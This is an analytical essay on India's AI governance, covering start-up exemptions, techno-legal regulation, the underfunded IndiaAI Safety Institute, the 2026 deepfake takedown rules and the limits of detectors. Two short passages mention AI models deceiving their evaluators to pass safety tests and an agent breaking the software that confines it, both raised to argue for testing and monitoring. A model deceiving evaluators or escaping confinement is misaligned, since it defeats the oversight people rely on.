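Singh's prediction has a real basis, because the same rule can cost a small company far more, relative to its size, than it costs a large one. If documenting a model costs ten million rupees, Google will hardly notice, but a start-up might have to give up several engineers.

A law can spare start-ups by limiting its heaviest duties to large developers. California's governor signed a law of this kind on 29 September 2025, eight days before Singh's speech. Its strictest requirements cover companies that train the most powerful models and have annual revenues above $500 million. Similar limits would exempt nearly every Indian start-up. The EU's AI Act sets lower maximum fines for small companies. MeitY knew that rules could treat start-ups differently, since Chandrasekhar had tried to exempt them from the permission rule in March 2024.

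A size limit does not solve every problem, because a lender with twenty employees can use a biased model, and its customers need the same protection as a large bank's. For uses like lending, a better test is how much damage a mistake could do, though some start-ups would then face real costs. Singh's argument is therefore fairly strong against requiring the same paperwork from every AI company, but it gives almost no reason to exempt the largest developers.

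Singh also spoke as if the EU's approach were the only alternative to having no AI law. But his own committee's survey of foreign rules included a South Korean law with moderate fines and a Japanese law of May 2025 that relies on non-binding guidelines. India could have passed a short act that settled who is liable for what, without copying the EU.

Akshaya Suresh, a partner at the Indian law firm JSA, defended the government's approach after the New Delhi summit, arguing that relying on existing law avoids overlapping compliance burdens that could slow innovation in a developing economy, according to JSA's *AI Summit 2026* (2026). A badly drafted act could create such burdens, but existing requirements are already so scattered that the Guidelines committee wanted the government to list them in a single circular.

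### Harm that no one can undo

Vaishnaw's view that regulation can follow technology is reasonable when mistakes are small and reversible, because officials can learn from the first cases and write better rules. Shikha Dahiya, a joint director at the IndiaAI Mission, similarly told Elets Technomedia that India avoids "premature regulation" of AI and concentrates on real-world harms rather than hypothetical ones.

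The argument fails for severe harm. Suppose criminals use a start-up's model to shut down a city's power grid, and patients die when hospital generators fail. The families can sue the start-up, but its assets might cover only a tiny part of the damage. The prospect of a lawsuit would not have made the company careful enough either, because it could never lose more than it owned. A duty to test the model before release applies while there is still time to prevent the deaths.

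The Guidelines committee accepted part of this. It listed loss of control over AI among the risks and recommended human oversight in critical infrastructure, with automatic cut-offs where systems act too fast for people to intervene. These safeguards apply to the organisation that runs the AI system, so they would help if the grid operator's own AI failed. They would do much less against criminals using someone else's model, who will ignore any rule about proper use. The government needs some power over the developer to address that danger, so the refusal to regulate the technology itself is the weakest part of the case.

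Testing models before release is not enough on its own. An analysis by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, warned that if current models can deceive their evaluators, more dangerous ones may pass national tests undetected. That is a reason to monitor models after release as well, but it doesn't make it any safer to wait for harm before regulating.

### From safety to impact

Singh took much the same approach to the international summits as India took at home, where its policy was to regulate uses of AI. In December 2025 he explained to the Oxford Policy Pod, a podcast run by students at Oxford's school of government, why India wanted to move the debate from the "safety" of the early summits to "impact". He argued for global governance that puts responsible use ahead of restrictions on development, according to the programme's summary of *From Safety to Impact* (2025).

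His main reason was unequal access. "AI must not become a force that deepens global inequality," he said in South Asian Herald's *In Conversation with Rajesh Mehta* (2026). The American Bazaar reported that he said on a podcast recorded at Davos that nearly 500 million people remained outside the digital economy for reasons such as illiteracy, poor connectivity and the lack of a smartphone. India's answer was AI that people can speak to in their own language. The summit's three themes were people (jobs and skills), planet (energy and climate) and progress (economic growth).

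Singh was right that the early summits, which focused on the most advanced models, offered little to a farmer who cannot use the internet. But bringing AI to that farmer makes safety more important. If a voice assistant tells her to mix a pesticide at ten times the right strength, she may be unable to read the label and catch the mistake. A service for people with little education needs more testing than one for software engineers, who can more easily check its answers.

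The Atlantic Council made a more general version of this criticism before the summit, arguing that six of the summit's seven working themes depended on the seventh, "Safe and Trusted AI". IndiaAI officials did not really disagree. Dahiya called safe and trusted AI the foundation of the mission, and Singh said that India was shaping norms on safety and fairness from a developing country's perspective. The dispute was over how much of the summit's attention and how many of its commitments should go to safety.

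Singh also wanted India to depend less on foreign models. He told the Davos podcast that an Indian model, hosted in India, would have "complete explainability". No one can yet fully explain how a large model arrives at its answers, though hosting one in India gives the government legal control over it and lets Indian researchers study it. Indian banks, hospitals and government offices that use foreign models have to rely heavily on the developers' own safety tests. India therefore had a strong interest in the testing commitments that the Bletchley summit had sought from those developers.

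## Techno-legal regulation and the IndiaAI Safety Institute

Vaishnaw doubted that a law could control AI by itself, so he favored what he called the techno-legal approach. It relies heavily on tools that detect or reduce the harms of AI, which the government would fund and legal duties would push companies to use.

### How Vaishnaw used the term

Vaishnaw was using the phrase "techno-legal" before the Paris summit, and he connected it with the AI Safety Institute when he announced that body on 30 January 2025, according to The Newsmen's *India Set to Launch Its Own Safe and Affordable AI Model*. At the NITI Aayog launch that September, he contrasted the idea with the approach of countries that treat AI safety as "a legal challenge, believing a law will ensure safety", according to Zee Business. In October he told the NDTV summit that combining a technical solution with regulation would work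 better than the approach of the EU, where "they simply focus on regulating things".

This is unfair to the EU, because the assessments its AI Act requires for high-risk systems also make the use of technical tools a legal duty. The clearer difference in 2025 was that India, unlike the EU, had not passed a law requiring the testing.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Vaishnaw named three kinds of tool for the technical half of this approach, according to News On AIR's *Union Minister Vaishnaw says AI regulation must follow techno-legal approach* (2026): methods to reduce bias, deepfake detectors accurate enough for use in court, and "unlearning" before a model goes into use. Unlearning means removing the effect of particular data from a trained model. A company that had trained a chatbot on stolen medical records, for example, could try to remove their effect without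 the expense of training a new chatbot from scratch.

At the New Delhi summit in February, Vaishnaw used the term "techno-legal" even more broadly. Business Today's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Calls For Global Tech-Legal AI Framework* (2026) reports that the government was exploring "techno-legal" ways to protect copyright and pay the creators whose books and films AI companies use for training. By then the term could describe almost any policy that combined a rule with software. Vaishnaw was still using it in October 2026.

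### The white paper's stricter definition

The office of Sood, the Principal Scientific Adviser, defined the techno-legal approach more exactly in a white paper on 23 January 2026, three days after the Davos panel. The approach means building governance into the design and operation of AI systems by default, according to Free Press Journal's *Indian Govt Unveils White Paper On Techno-Legal Framework To Strengthen AI Governance*. Sood's office wanted systems that make some harms difficult to cause, whereas a deepfake detector is used to find harm in something an AI system has already made.

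The law firm AMLEGALS, in *Top 14 Insights from “Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance”*, lists five stages at which the safeguards would apply: data collection, data protection, training, the use of the trained model, and AI agents. For example, a hospital might want to train a model on its patients' scans. Software could block the release of a scan unless the patient's consent is on file, and keep a log for auditors. The hospital could also use differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that nobody can work out one person's data from the model. The white paper acknowledges that such privacy protection can make a model less useful or less inclusive. The noise tends to obscure data from small groups first, so patients with a rare disease might get worse diagnoses.

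Rahul Matthan, who writes on technology policy, doubted in January 2025 that such tools could establish who is liable when several companies contribute to an AI system. Four volunteers at iSPIRT, an Indian software think tank, replied in *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation*. Their best argument is that India has 1.4 billion people and far too few judges and auditors to examine every AI harm, whereas software can check consent millions of times a day at little cost.

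The volunteers also argued that a policy can become computer code as long as its rules are "unambiguous and computable". Whether a patient has consented is often a yes-or-no question, but software cannot settle whether a loan decision was unfair or a video is satire. They conceded that current technology may be unable to prevent the misuse of data in advance, and hoped for tools that find violations afterwards. The approach therefore works best for permissions and record-keeping, and much less well where the law requires judgement.

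The white paper has no legal force. It proposed a national database of AI incidents, to which companies, researchers and civil society groups could report failures. It relied on voluntary commitments for practices such as red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The government would offer incentives to companies with good practices, according to Lokmat Times' *India unveils "techno-legal" AI governance framework to balance innovation and risk* (2026).

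### A safety institute without walls

The IndiaAI Safety Institute is supposed to supply the technical part of techno-legal regulation. MeitY had consulted industry, academics, civil society and international bodies on the institute's design by 20 December 2024, according to a reply in the Rajya Sabha (2024). When Vaishnaw announced the institute six weeks later, the ministry said it would help researchers and developers build "tools, frameworks and processes for AI safety", as quoted in The Week's *India to soon launch its own AI model at affordable cost* (2025).

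The institute has a hub-and-spoke design. The IndiaAI Mission is the hub, and universities, research bodies and companies are the spokes, each taking on projects under the mission's safety programme. Vaishnaw called it a "virtual network of institutions". According to The Week, Singh described it in October 2025 as one of India's key institutional mechanisms for governing AI, and included civil society organisations among the spokes. He did not claim that the institute could compel companies to act.

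This design saves the cost of a new laboratory and draws on existing expertise. But a professor with a three-year grant to study machine unlearning is not free to drop that work to test a worrying new model. Testing a new model within a fortnight requires a permanent team, and MeitY has not said how many staff the institute itself employs.

The mission's five-year budget gives Safe and Trusted AI 20.46 crore rupees (a little over two million dollars), or about 0.2 per cent of the total, according to *Impact of Emergence of Artificial Intelligence and Related Issues*, a March 2026 report by the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. Computing power gets 223 times as much, and the mission's own overheads and contingencies get five times as much. The government fixed these sums before the institute existed and funds some related research elsewhere, so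 total spending on safety is probably higher. Even so, the budget is hard to reconcile with Dahiya's description of safety as the foundation of the mission.

More than 2,000 applicants responded to the first call for projects, and the mission chose eight. They include work on machine unlearning at IIT Jodhpur, work on bias in healthcare at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur, and an open-source auditing toolkit from Civic Data Labs. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) lists the subjects of a second call, including watermarking, deepfake detection and tools for stress-testing AI systems.

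When the committee asked about progress on four of the first projects, MeitY reported a result from only one. A team at IIT Roorkee had developed an initial method for balancing training data. If a bank's old records contain few women who repaid large loans, for example, the method could correct the imbalance before a developer trains a model on them. This would help an Indian developer, but not a bank that buys a finished model from abroad, because the bank has no access to the training data. The ministry's answer may be out of date, since the committee began taking evidence in January 2025.

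Later official descriptions mostly cover what the institute is meant to do. In January 2026, a year after Vaishnaw's announcement, the white paper still used the future tense for the institute's role as the main centre for testing AI systems. Dahiya told Elets Technomedia before the New Delhi summit that the institute's tasks were risk assessments, safety tests, bias audits and advice to regulators. In the second half of March, after the summit, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) reported that tools and frameworks were still in development. As of late 2026, there was no public record of the institute testing a frontier model.

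The IndiaAI Safety Institute can study any model that the public can use or download, but it needs the developer's agreement to examine one before release because it has no legal power to demand access. The AI Governance Guidelines assign it technical validation and safety research. The government told Parliament in December 2025 that the guidelines created no new statutory oversight bodies or independent audits, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025).

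### The deepfake rules of February 2026

The legal side of techno-legal regulation is well developed only for deepfakes. MeitY notified an amendment to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and it took effect on 20 February, the day Vaishnaw closed the summit.

The amendment's definition of "synthetically generated information" covers audio, images and video, according to Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas' *Legislative Update* (2026), so the labelling duties do not apply to a false news story that a chatbot writes. The definition also excludes ordinary editing. MeitY clarified that teaching material, technical corrections and changes made for clarity need no label if they do not misrepresent anything, according to India TV's *Good faith AI use exempt as India tightens synthetic content rules* (2026).

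Synthetic content that falls under the rules must carry a clear and permanent label. The rules also require provenance information, meaning a record of where a file came from, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. Asianet Newsable (2026) reported that platforms must use automated tools to check whether content is synthetic and act on the results, and that a platform risks losing safe harbour if it knowingly allows content that breaks the rules.

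A label does not make an illegal video legal, and the amendment cut the time that platforms have to remove one. MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, gives these deadlines:

| Reason for removal | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Order from a court or the government | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Nudity, sexual content or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints asking for removal of prohibited content | 72 hours | 36 hours |

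In the earlier example of the schoolteacher whom a deepfake shows confessing to bribery, the app that made the video should have labelled it, and the platform should have checked it at upload. If both failed, she can complain to the platform without going to court. The video probably counts as a morphed image of her, which would give the platform two hours to remove it. If the platform disagrees, it has 36 hours to act on her complaint, by which time every parent at the school may have seen the clip. The new deadlines are an improvement for her if platforms obey them. In August 2026 the Bombay High Court complained that victims still had to go to court, which suggests that some platforms did not.

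The three-hour deadline is harder to defend. It applies to all content, not only AI-generated posts, according to The Hindu's explainer *What has government laid down on AI labelling* (2026). DW noted that officials can order the removal of material they consider illegal under any Indian law, including laws on public order and national security. If someone posts a genuine video of police beating a protester and a removal order arrives at two in the morning, the platform has until five to find a lawyer, check the order and decide whether to resist. It may lose safe harbour if it wrongly refuses but faces almost no penalty if it wrongly obeys, so most platforms will take the video down.

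While the draft rules were out for comment, Vaishnaw said the issue involved "a delicate balance between freedom of speech and the protection of our democracy", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*. MeitY's exemption for good-faith editing protects some harmless uses of AI. Neither his statement nor the exemption solves the problem of a bad order, because the police video isn't synthetic. Two hours is reasonable for intimate images, which do severe harm quickly and seldom have public value. For disputed political material, the government could have allowed more time or required a prompt independent review of each order.

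### Was India's approach a global template?

At the closing press conference on 20 February, Vaishnaw said that many countries had congratulated India on its approach to synthetic content and three wanted a similar framework. He expected labelling and watermarking to become a global template, and said he had "not found anyone who has opposed it", Asianet Newsable reported. Earlier in the summit he had said India was discussing technical and legal solutions for deepfakes with more than 30 countries, according to Lokmat Times' *In talks with over 30 countries on technical and legal solutions*.

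He did not name the three countries, so nobody can check whether they changed their laws. The congratulations also came on the day the amendment took effect, before it had produced any results. Diplomats at a summit tend to be polite about the host's policies.

Interest in labelling was wide and did not start with India. The EU's AI Act of 2024 already required disclosure of deepfakes, and China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025. Other Asian governments had taken different approaches to AI as a whole. Clifford Chance's *Artificial Intelligence in 2026* compares India's amendment with general AI laws in South Korea and Vietnam and softer guidance in Japan and Singapore. The New Delhi Declaration does not oblige its signatories to copy India's rules either. Vaishnaw had good grounds for saying that governments shared his worry about deepfakes, but much weaker grounds for saying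 that they were adopting his solution.

### How well the tools work

The amendment requires platforms to check content automatically, so its success depends on detectors. Vaishnaw said in October 2025 that a tool from IIT Jodhpur could detect any deepfake with over 90 per cent accuracy, NDTV reported. He did not say which videos the researchers had used to test it, or how often it mistook a real video for a fake.

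That second figure matters a great deal on a large platform. Suppose users upload a million videos in a day and 10,000 of them are deepfakes. A detector that is right 90 per cent of the time about both kinds catches 9,000 deepfakes but also flags 99,000 genuine videos. Only one flagged video in twelve is fake, so a platform that labels or removes everything the tool flags would mostly penalise people who have done nothing wrong. With 99.9 per cent accuracy, about ten flagged videos in eleven would be fake, which is good enough to be useful, but the tool would still flag nearly a thousand genuine videos a day.

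The tool is also a long way from the court-proof detector that Vaishnaw wanted at Davos. A judge could treat its result as one piece of evidence, along with proof of where the schoolteacher was that day, but could hardly convict someone on it alone. Detectors also tend to do worse on fakes from newer generators than on the fakes they were trained on, so one that passes a court's test this year may fail it next year. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, says in *Synthetic media and its identification and detection* that telling deepfakes from real media has become increasingly hard.

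Watermarks avoid some of this trouble because the AI company adds the mark when its system creates the file. They work well for honest users of a cooperative company's product. But a blackmailer can choose a free model that adds no mark, or film the screen with a phone to remove the metadata. A missing watermark therefore doesn't prove that a file is genuine, and viewers who get used to labels may trust an unlabelled fake more than they would have before. Cryptographic provenance, which the white paper discusses, is more promising for genuine material. For example, if a news agency's camera signs each video, viewers can verify that the agency recorded it and that nobody has altered it since.

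Unlearning is the least mature of the three tools Vaishnaw named. Researchers have repeatedly recovered information that unlearning had supposedly removed from a model, sometimes with only a little further training. In those cases the method had suppressed the information without removing it. Suppression may be enough to stop a chatbot from repeating a patient's address to ordinary users, but it is poor protection when anyone can download the model and retrain it.

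### Cyberattacks and loss of control

None of these tools does much about the risks that seem to have moved Vaishnaw towards a law in 2026. A bank cannot use a deepfake detector to find out whether a new model can break into its systems. Unlearning might in theory remove a model's knowledge of hacking, but finding a flaw in software takes much the same skill as fixing one, so the model would probably become a worse programmer too.

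The government told Parliament in December 2025 that it was funding cybersecurity research at the IITs, and the white paper expects the Safety Institute to develop cybersecurity tools. Better defences will help regardless of which model an attacker uses, but someone still has to test the models to learn how strong the defences need to be. The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the New Delhi summit do not cover such testing. According to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, the companies promised to publish statistics on how people use AI and to evaluate their models in more languages.

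The white paper comes closest to addressing the problem of control in its stage on AI agents. An agent that pays a company's bills could run inside software that blocks any payment above a fixed limit. Techno-legal regulation is most convincing here because the safeguard doesn't depend on the agent's good behaviour. But it fails if the agent can break the software that confines it, which is more likely with models that have strong hacking abilities.

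India would need to examine such models before Indian companies rely on them, and the Safety Institute is the obvious body to do it. In March 2026 the parliamentary committee recommended that the government explore comprehensive legislation against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*. A statute could require developers to give the institute access to their models. Regulatory sandboxes were the closest to this of the ideas MeitY was reportedly studying in July, but companies usually enter a sandbox by choice, so a developer with something to hide would stay out.
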